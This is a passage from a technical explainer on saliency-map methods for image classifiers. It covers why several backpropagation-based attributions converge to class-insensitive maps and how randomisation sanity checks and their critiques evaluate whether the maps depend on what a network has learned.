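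DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image and passes the differences back, keeping separate totals for positive and negative contributions. At each layer, negative weights switch the sign of contributions from the layer above, so the two totals keep influencing each other. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange so that each total passed through its own chain of matrices, and the altered method converged as predicted. This is good evidence that the exchange keeps DeepLIFT sensitive to the class.

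### What happens in DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation

The theorem does not cover DeConvNet or Guided Backpropagation, because both use the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, and the backward ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues describe the two methods' failure as a different kind and refer to the image-recovery theory for an explanation.

The small network from earlier shows how the backward ReLU can remove the difference between classes. For the input (2, 1), its hidden neurons output 1, 3 and 0, and the weights 4, −1 and 1 give a score of 1. Suppose a second class has the weights 3, −5 and 2, which give a score of −12.

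| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −12 |
| Gradient | (3, −5) | (−2, −8) |
| DeConvNet, starting from 1 | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (4, −4) | (3, −3) |

The network gives the first class a much higher score, mostly because the second hidden neuron lowers the second class's score. Both signal methods discard that neuron's negative value, so their maps are the same for both classes after scaling. But a class with a positive weight for that neuron would receive a different map.

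In a deeper network, the backward ReLUs also make the signals more similar. Two signals without negative values cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. If the layers are wide, their weights are random with mean zero, and the gates do not depend on those weights, two signals that start at right angles have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one backward ReLU, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Without the backward ReLUs, the similarity would stay near zero. The signals converge more slowly than they would with non-negative matrices, but they continue to converge at every layer.

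### Why patterns line up

PatternNet has no backward ReLU, and its patterns can contain negative numbers, so its convergence needs another explanation. A linear pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs and w is its filter. Sixt and colleagues point out that this resembles one step of power iteration, which finds the direction in which data vary most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix.

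Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, and two neurons have the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1). The filters are at right angles, but the patterns point along (9, 1) and (9, −1) and have a cosine similarity of 0.976. Both neurons appear to detect mainly the first input because it varies more.

For ReLU neurons, Sixt and colleagues apply the same argument to a₊, but their formula for it uses the average output over active inputs instead of the published version's average over all inputs. Only their version makes a₊ a covariance among the active inputs.

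One multiplication does not always bring patterns close together. In the two-pixel example with a very strong distractor, the data vary mainly along (1, 1), but the pattern remains (1, 0), 45 degrees away. The argument therefore describes a tendency, and the measurements are stronger evidence. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions. In almost all the pattern matrices of VGG-16, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so most signals leave a layer close to one direction.

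Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may be desirable for PatternNet, because it is meant to recover the signal direction. That is reasonable if different neurons detect the same thing. But if the maps for "cat" and "dog" both show the direction in which photographs vary most, they describe the data more than either class.

PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the filters element by element. There is no simple way to derive the singular values of such a product from those of the two matrices, and Sixt and colleagues found no theorem strong enough to prove convergence. They did show that the largest singular value dominates more in these products than in the filters alone, and that the main directions of neighbouring layers tend to match. This evidence comes from a single set of patterns for one network.

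### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by replacing the backward signal at a chosen layer with random vectors and recording how similar the resulting signals became in layers closer to the input. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Method | Covered by the theorem | Signals lined up |
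|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP-α1β0 | yes | yes |
| LRP-α2β1 | no | yes |
| LRP-α5β4 | no | less strongly on VGG-16 |
| PatternNet | no | yes |
| PatternAttribution | no | yes, but more slowly |
| DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation | no | yes |
| Basic LRP rule | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | no | no |

The methods that converged reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For LRP-α1β0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. LRP-α5β4 kept more of the starting signal on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

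In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position. A value near 1 therefore means that the channels at that position keep the same proportions, but the class could still make some positions stronger than others. Such differences would show up in their direct comparison of the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and is 1 for identical images. Converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 looked the same until Sixt and colleagues displayed the tiny difference between them.

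They also randomised the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer to the first. Maps from the same converging methods still had an SSIM close to 1 with the original maps after some convolutional layers were randomised, while maps from the other methods changed. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50. When only the last layer of VGG-16 was random, the PatternAttribution map changed sign but kept its pattern, as expected from a rank-one product.

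Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object. A map that outlines the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. They add that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

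### Replies from the developers of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's original developers, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps should stay partly the same when the upper layers change. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark in every case. They make this argument about random upper layers, but it applies equally to different classes.

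The argument explains why maps for different classes share dark areas, but not why the cat should be as bright in the map for "spaniel" as in the map for "Persian cat". The lower layers respond to both animals, and only the upper layers can distinguish them.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-rated patches of 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in the prediction. They report that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better on this test than the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients. This shows that the maps highlight regions that the prediction depends on. But on photographs with one main object, a map that outlines the object whichever class it is meant to explain would also do well, so the result is compatible with the rank-one theorem.

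In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write LRP as a product of matrices and prove that, for the αβ-rule, the bounds on its values do not depend on the size of the weights. Doubling all of a neuron's weights doubles the gradient through it but does not change how LRP divides relevance among its inputs. Binder et al. regard this as robustness and offer it as the reason LRP reacts so little to random upper layers.

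The rank-one theorem explains why the upper layers and the class both have little effect on the maps. Bounded values alone cannot explain this, since a rotation never makes a vector longer but still keeps different signals distinct. Randomising a layer also changes the relative sizes and signs of its weights, which affect the shares.

### Repairs

One repair, composite LRP, uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule only in the convolutional ones. According to Sixt and colleagues, this makes VGG-16 maps respond to the upper layers, but mostly by brightening some regions and darkening others. The details within each region stay the same because the signals still align in the convolutional layers. The repair did not work on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. In the backward pass, an averaging layer follows it and sends the same signal to every position,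 so the upper layers cannot even brighten one region relative to another.

Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales both to the same total and subtracts the second from the first. In the two-dimensional example, the signals after three multiplications are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Dividing each by its total of 27 and subtracting gives (1/27, −1/27), which points towards the first class. The subtraction recovers some information about the class, but the difference shrinks with every layer. After 15 multiplications it would be about 0.00000007, close to the limit of precision of the 32-bit numbers that most networks use.

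Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts earlier, at the last fully connected layer, where it combines the shares from the positive weights with those from the negative weights. This introduces negative values before the signals have aligned. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction increases class sensitivity, but expect the effect to disappear in networks with more fully connected layers below it. They consider passing negative values through every layer, as DeepLIFT does, more promising.

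For Guided Backpropagation, the usual repair is Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its class sensitivity from the Grad-CAM factor.

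## What happens to the maps when the network is randomised

A map that barely depends on the class might still depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by comparing maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or had learned random labels. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed under random weights. This result is one of the best-known arguments against Guided Backpropagation.

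### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

The weight test starts with a trained network and the map it gives for one image and one class. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers.
2. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar it is to the original.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.

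Cascading randomisation replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the top layer down, until the whole network is random. A network with a random top layer can no longer classify anything, so a map that is useful for debugging should change at the first step. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much the map depends on each layer.

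For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a new network of the same design until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot have explained how the images relate to their labels.

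The main network in the weight test was Inception v3, a publicly available ImageNet classifier with 93.9 per cent top-five accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights, biases and normalisation variables in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also used two small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey images of clothing. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy, and the other was fully connected and reached 98.7 per cent. The label test used only these small networks. Drawing the random weights from a uniform rather than a normal distribution did not change the results.

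The earlier step image, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), illustrates what can survive randomisation. Its Guided Backpropagation map with the filter (−1, 0, 1) was (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0). If the random filter (2, −3, 0.5) replaces the original, the responses at positions 2 to 5 become 0, 0.5, −2.5 and −0.5. Only the neuron at position 3 is then active, and the map becomes (0, 2, −3, 0.5, 0, 0). Most of the values have changed, but both maps are non-zero only around the step, so a viewer would see an edge in the same place. This does not happen with every filter, since one whose weights add up to more than zero would also mark the bright side of the step.

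### How to measure the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels and are 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The signed version ranks pixels from most negative to most positive, while the unsigned version ranks them by absolute value. For the two maps of the step image, the unsigned correlation is 0.66 and the signed one is 0.13, so the maps largely agree on which pixels matter but not on whether those pixels raise or lower the score.

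The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. One is SSIM, which Sixt and colleagues also used to compare maps for different classes. The other, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), divides each map into cells of 16×16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. "Gradient" here means a change of brightness across the picture, not the derivative of a score. A high HOG correlation means the two maps have outlines in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet photographs, because the digits and clothes are too unlike natural images.

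To calibrate the measures, they compared pure noise with the maps of 50 photographs. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure. A high value therefore means that two maps have something in common, though this may come from the photograph rather than the network.

### Results by method

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
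| Grad-CAM | changes, but less clearly | breaks up into separate patches |
| Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, picture stays | signs change, picture stays |
| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changes | not described |

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues found no change in the maps from Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM on any network or measure, however many layers they randomised. Randomising single layers gave the same result. They also ran Guided Backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a fully random copy were practically indistinguishable, so a radiologist using them to check which parts of an X-ray the network relies on would have learned nothing about its training.

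Guided Grad-CAM is the product of Grad-CAM, which responds to the weights, and Guided Backpropagation. It fails the randomisation test because nearly all the detail in the product comes from Guided Backpropagation.

"No change" is probably too strong as a general description. When Nie and colleagues randomised VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map showed background that was missing from the trained network's map, and randomising only the first layer made the map blurry. This result may differ from reports of no change because the networks differed, or because the measures used give little weight to a missing background. The images may also matter, since digits and X-rays have dark, nearly empty backgrounds that leave trained filters little to remove.

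The label test gave a milder result. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive values over most of the digit, and a viewer who saw only that map would have found it plausible. Later summaries often omit this difference between the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) says that the method fails both. It clearly fails the weight test, but the label test mainly shows that people cannot tell by eye whether a Guided Backpropagation map comes from a network that has learned anything about digits.

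For Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as it did for the gradient. But the maps stayed similar to the originals by the other three measures, and the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several blocks were randomised.

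The cause is the multiplication by the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues examined this by multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors in place of the gradient. For example, multiplying an image with pixels (1, 2, 4, 8) by the vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives (1, −2, 4, −8) and (−1, −2, 4, 8). The unsigned rank correlation between these products is 1, because the image alone determines their sizes, while the signed one is −0.2. Random vectors whose entries also vary in size would lower the unsigned correlation but not remove it. Most pixels in MNIST images are zero, so the products are zero in the same places whatever the gradient is.

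Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the pixels, so such multiplication cannot explain its failure. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to the gates and the positive weights in the upper layers.

The result for Grad-CAM is also less clear than its reputation suggests. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, counts only two methods that fully passed, presumably the gradient and Grad-CAM. But on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least as measured by SSIM, along with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that a Grad-CAM map is a small grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, which makes it smooth. SSIM compared windows of five pixels, and smooth maps look similar within windows that small.

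In the current version of the paper, from November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues updated the Guided Backpropagation experiments because of a bug. They stated that the results and conclusions remained the same. Copies from 2018 may show different maps, but they did not mark which pictures changed.

### What follows from a failed test

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network cannot help with tasks that depend on the training, such as debugging a model or finding out what relationship it has learned between images and labels. They don't call such a map worthless, because it may still depend on the network's architecture, which can have a large effect on its own. They cite earlier work in which a convolutional network with no prior training removed noise from a photograph after being fitted to that photograph alone. But few people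 use saliency maps to learn only about the architecture.

The result of the test also depends on the network the method runs on. Adebayo and colleagues left Guided Backpropagation out of their analysis of a linear model because they considered it undefined there. Kindermans and colleagues treat it as defined for a linear model, where it returns the weights. Randomising the weights would then replace the whole map, and the method would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a related point about the task, reporting that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

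### The edge detector as evidence

Separately from the randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which also marked features that seemed relevant to the class. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", even when it comes from a program with no access to the classifier. They warn of confirmation bias, because people who see the outline of the object they expect tend to accept the map as an explanation.

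The resemblance to edge maps is good evidence against judging maps by eye, but on its own it is weak evidence that a method ignores the network. A classifier may well rely on edges, in which case a faithful map would also look like an edge map. The case against Guided Backpropagation depends on both the resemblance and the randomisation result, since an edge detector's output also stays the same when the weights or labels are random.

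Adebayo and colleagues find it "not unreasonable" to see some saliency methods as image processing that involves no learning, such as edge detection, segmentation or noise removal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further than the evidence when it says that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "are essentially edge detectors". Trained convolutional layers remove background that an edge detector would mark. If the input is shifted by a striped pattern that the network's biases cancel, the stripes add edges to an edge detector's output but not to the Guided Backpropagation map.

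### The signal methods that the 2018 paper left out

Adebayo and colleagues tested neither PatternNet nor DeConvNet. For DeConvNet, pictures by Nie and colleagues mostly make up for this, showing that the method reproduced the photograph on a VGG-16 with random weights. Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the top layer down and found that PatternAttribution maps kept their pattern.

For PatternNet, one would first have to decide what to do with the patterns. If the randomised network keeps the trained network's patterns, the random weights can affect the map only through the gates, the switches and the size of the starting value, because the backward pass uses patterns in place of weights. Any similarity to the original map would then come partly from the reused patterns.

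Learning new patterns for the random network is fairer, but the maps might still be similar. Sixt and colleagues pointed out that the covariance of the inputs pulls patterns towards the directions in which the data vary most. It would affect the patterns of random and trained filters in the same way, at least in the first layer, where both networks receive the same photographs. A PatternNet map that stayed similar after randomisation might therefore show what is common in photographs.

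### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each of several objects in a picture and names them. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the weight test to three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each, and made maps for both the box coordinates and the class.

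The maps were judged by eye on 15 detections. Each method gained or lost a point on each of six questions about its map for the fully randomised detector, such as whether the map looked like an edge map, marked only the object in question or had changed in texture. A method that gained a point on any question received an extra point, so the highest possible score was 7.

| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
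|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation's best score, a 7 on EfficientDet-D0, does not support this, because that detector has no ReLUs. They note that without ReLUs the method behaves like the ordinary gradient, so the 7 is in effect a score for the gradient.

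Results on the other two detectors were mixed. On SSD, both methods produced something like an edge map once the weights were random, and both scored 5. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation did much worse than Integrated Gradients. With random weights, its maps showed a checkerboard pattern, which raised their SSIM with the original maps even though the centre of the pattern had moved.

The paper is unclear about whether Guided Backpropagation passed. According to the discussion, all the methods pass for all the detectors, but according to the captions, Faster R-CNN fails. One reason may be the very low standard for passing, since a single point on any of the six questions was enough. The results are a useful warning that the outcome varies between networks, but they don't overturn the 2018 finding because they come from so few detections and the rating wasn't blind.

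### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use cascading randomisation to support a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own image classifier, finds a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the maps probably mark the regions the model actually uses. The test cannot show this, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would also have a similarity of about zero and pass. The shift test of Kindermans and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since a blank map passes it but fails cascading randomisation.

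*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the most detailed recent numbers. It ran the cascade on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which people have outlined the objects. It did not test any of the signal methods, but its results help to show how much a map can stay the same for reasons unrelated to training. Each cell below gives the unsigned rank correlation and then the HOG correlation between the maps of the trained and fully randomised networks.

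| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | map constant | 0.13 / 0.87 |

The first four rows agree well with the 2018 results. The gradient and Grad-CAM keep little of the picture, while the methods that multiply by the pixel values keep part of it. ViT-B/16 was only partly randomised, because its normalisation layers and the weights that determine its attention kept their trained values. This may have made some of its maps more alike.

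KernelSHAP divides a photograph into patches of similar colour, hides them in many combinations and estimates a value for each patch from the changes in the network's score. Randomising VGG-16 left the outlines in KernelSHAP's maps almost unchanged, because they come from the photograph, but the new ranking of the patches was nearly unrelated to the old one. A high HOG correlation therefore does not by itself show that a method ignores the weights. The case against Guided Backpropagation is stronger because its rank correlations also stayed high.

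*Playing the Network Backward* also proposes comparing the calculations behind two maps. It treats the backward pass as a random walk from the score down to the pixels, and measures the distance between two networks by how much their likely routes differ. The distance is 0 if each route has the same probability in both networks and 1 if the networks share no route. For versions of the gradient and of LRP, the distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomised. It levelled off near the value for two networks with independent random weights, which was mostly between 0.94 and 0.97. Across photographs, the distance was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

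Two maps can thus look alike even though the networks produced them in quite different ways. Something similar probably happens in Guided Backpropagation, where two sets of random filters share no weights but add up to nearly the same patch of the image. This explains how the similarity arises but does not make the map more useful, because the user sees only the map. The paper acknowledges this and states that a map that fails the ordinary test is still unsuitable for debugging.

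## Objections to the randomisation tests

Critics of the randomisation tests accept that a useful saliency map must depend on the model. They argue, however, that whether a map changes under randomisation does not reliably show whether it is useful.

Binder and colleagues recount an early objection from Sundararajan and Taly, who pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if one compares signed maps instead of absolute values. This helps methods whose signs carry meaning, but not Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same in the original experiments whether or not signs were kept.

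### When one object fills the picture

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images may determine the result of a randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The map for a network trained to read digits should mark that digit, and the map for a random network may mark it too because the network has nothing else to respond to. The two maps then agree even though neither is wrong. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect, since many show a single centred object.

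A network with two hidden neurons and no biases illustrates the argument. The first neuron receives the left half of a picture as a single number, and the second receives the right half. In the trained network, both filters are 1 and the output weights are 2 and 0, because only the left half matters for the task. The random network happens to have filters of 0.5 and 1.2 and output weights of 1 and 0.5. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation give the same maps here:

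| Input | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), one object | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1), two objects | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.6) |

With one object, the maps are identical after scaling for display. The difference between the networks appears only when both halves contain something.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore want to average the difference between the maps over several tasks, where a task is a joint distribution of images and labels:

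Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

S(x; M) is the map that network M gives for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. The formula comes from a causal diagram in which the task is called a confounder. That term is slightly misleading, because the original test runs both networks on the same image, so differences between images cannot distort the comparison. The issue is whether a result from one kind of task holds for others. The formula is also more lenient than the original test, since a clear difference on a single task is normally enough to make Λ non-zero.

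Their first experiment shows how lenient the test is. They removed half of the digit from each MNIST image with probability 1/2 and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. Guided Backpropagation passes because its maps differ clearly between trained and random networks on the new task, although they hardly differ on the ordinary one.

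Two further experiments put several objects into each image. In the first, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99 per cent test accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and both maps looked different from the random network's.

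The other experiment used 64×64-pixel ImageNet photographs from ten classes, split into two groups of five. Each image paired a photograph from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, and the label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Its maps marked only the espresso with either method. The maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for the pretrained network without fine-tuning marked both halves.

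The experiment with added shapes is the better evidence, because it compares two trained networks that differ only in their training labels. It contradicts the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on training. But the evidence from all three experiments is example maps, without similarity scores.

The pairs of photographs also suit Guided Backpropagation unusually well. The baboon never affects the label, so the convolutional layers can learn to stop responding to it, and closed forward gates then remove it from the map for every class. An ordinary ImageNet network has to recognise both the cat and the dog in a photograph, and Guided Backpropagation applied to such a network marks both animals for either class.

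The objection also does not explain why the gradient passed and the other method failed. Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient on the same single-object images, and its maps changed a great deal, so such images do not by themselves make the maps of two networks look alike.

### How noise helps a method pass

Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient under randomisation but better when they blurred the patches that each map rated highest. They traced part of this discrepancy to the similarity measures, and suggest that gradient maps change under randomisation partly because they are noisy.

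For two small windows at the same place in maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average in a window, σ² is the variance, and σ_AB is the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the averages and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that returned pure noise would get the best possible result. Its SSIM would be at most C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

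Adding noise to a map can also help a method pass a randomisation test. Suppose a method computes the same map for the trained and the random network, with a variance of 0.01, and then adds independent noise with a variance of 0.03 to each. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the SSIM constant C₂ is usually 0.0009. If the averages are equal, SSIM is (0.02 + 0.0009) / (0.08 + 0.0009), or about 0.26. Without the noise it would be 1. The low score makes the method appear highly sensitive to the weights, although the informative part of its map does not depend on them.

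Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between two maps. If one first divides each map by its root mean square, this difference is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps with a mean of zero. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. Earlier research had found that gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically like noise.

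The theorems are almost obvious, since any similarity measure will rate two unrelated maps as dissimilar. Their important consequence is that a low score does not show whether the maps differ because of the weights or because of noise. The gradient's pass is therefore weaker evidence in its favour, but Guided Backpropagation's failure still counts against it, because independent noise does not make two maps more alike.

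SSIM can also overstate similarity. The highest score that two unrelated windows can get approaches 1 as their variances shrink, and two with variances of 0.0001 can score 0.82. A map that is dark except for a few bright pixels has many low-variance windows, and Guided Backpropagation maps contain many zeros. The original protocol may have made this worse by dividing each map by its largest absolute value, because one extreme pixel then darkens all the others. SSIM may therefore understate how much Guided Backpropagation maps change, but their rank correlations also stayed high.

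### What survives below the random layers

The weight test randomises a network from the top down. Until the last stage, some lower layers keep their trained weights and so respond to the photograph as before. Binder and colleagues prove that the random layers above tend to preserve which of these responses matter most.

Consider a neuron in the lowest random layer, and divide its inputs into n_L large activations and n_S small ones, where every large activation is at least K times any small one. The neuron's new weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations together raise the neuron's value, the probability that the small ones raise it by at least as much is no more than

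1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

| K | Equal numbers | Ten times as many small activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column compares the top 5 per cent of activations with the bottom 50 per cent. Binder and colleagues made such comparisons in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, averaging over 1,000 photographs, and found low probabilities. In most layers of the first two networks, at least 30 per cent of the activations are zero, so they cannot overtake any others.

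A region that strongly activates the trained layers will therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers too, so a faithful map should still mark it. In one example, Binder and colleagues replaced the weights above layer 12 of VGG-16 with five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and largely ignored the surface of a lake.

The theorem has two limits that matter for Guided Backpropagation. It covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues support its extension to whole networks mainly with examples. It also concerns the size of a contribution more than its sign. Random weights are negative as often as positive, so a region that supported a class may count against it after randomisation, and a signed map should show this change. Binder and colleagues agree that the test should use signed maps.

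The theorem also does not justify a map that stays the same to the end of the cascade. Guided Backpropagation still produced the same map once every layer was random. Only the photograph and the architecture were unchanged by then, so the map cannot have come from trained lower layers.

Randomising one layer at a time is also a poor test on networks with skip connections. A ResNet block adds the output of its own layers to a copy of its input, so randomising those layers leaves the copy intact. If the copy contributes 9 to a score of 10 and the random layers contribute −1 instead of 1, the new score is 8, and a faithful map should barely change. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, and that the LRP map remained largely the same. This objection does not apply to the 2018 result for Guided Backpropagation,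 because Inception v3 has no skip connections of this kind.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect, but object to ranking methods by how far the similarity falls.

### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing the maps only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that such changes are hard to define formally or apply only to particular architectures. The first suggestion is also somewhat circular, because finding the relevant pixels requires a saliency method.

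*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposes two other modifications. The smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT) averages several maps before comparing them, which reduces the influence of noise. In the noisy example above, averaging 30 maps with independent noise would lower the noise variance from 0.03 to 0.001 and raise SSIM from 0.26 to about 0.91, which would reveal that the method is insensitive to the weights. Smooth MPRT should therefore reduce the advantage of noisy methods such as the gradient. It should have little effect on results for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps are much less noisy.

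Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. It assumes that a random network should give a less orderly explanation. Guided Backpropagation could do well on this test because, as Nie and colleagues found, its map from a random VGG-16 shows background that the trained network's map leaves out. But complexity does not depend on where a map is bright. Two maps that mark opposite corners of a photograph can be equally complex, so a method could fail this test even if randomisation changed its map completely.

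### The test in papers from 2026

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, ran the weight test on their own methods. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks without negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. The split is based on the identity max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b. SplitLRP then applies LRP to the split network.

They randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after:

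| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| DeConvNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

The gradient's rank correlation is probably as high as 0.42 because Captum, the library they used, returns absolute values for this method by default.

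The table also includes DeConvNet, which the 2018 study did not test. Randomising the three fully connected layers left the order of the pixels almost unchanged, much as Nie and colleagues had seen with Guided Backpropagation. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the figures don't show the effect of randomising them.

By SSIM alone, DeConvNet and SplitLRP seem to depend on the weights more than DeepLIFT does, but the other two measures give the opposite result. A change of scale may explain this, since multiplying every value in a map by 2.5 leaves the rank correlation at 1 but lowers SSIM to about 0.48 if SSIM's constants are negligible. Zimmermann and Loho claim that two of their other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, depend on the weights more than all the baselines. SSIM supports this, but by HOG the maps from both methods changed much less than the gradient's.

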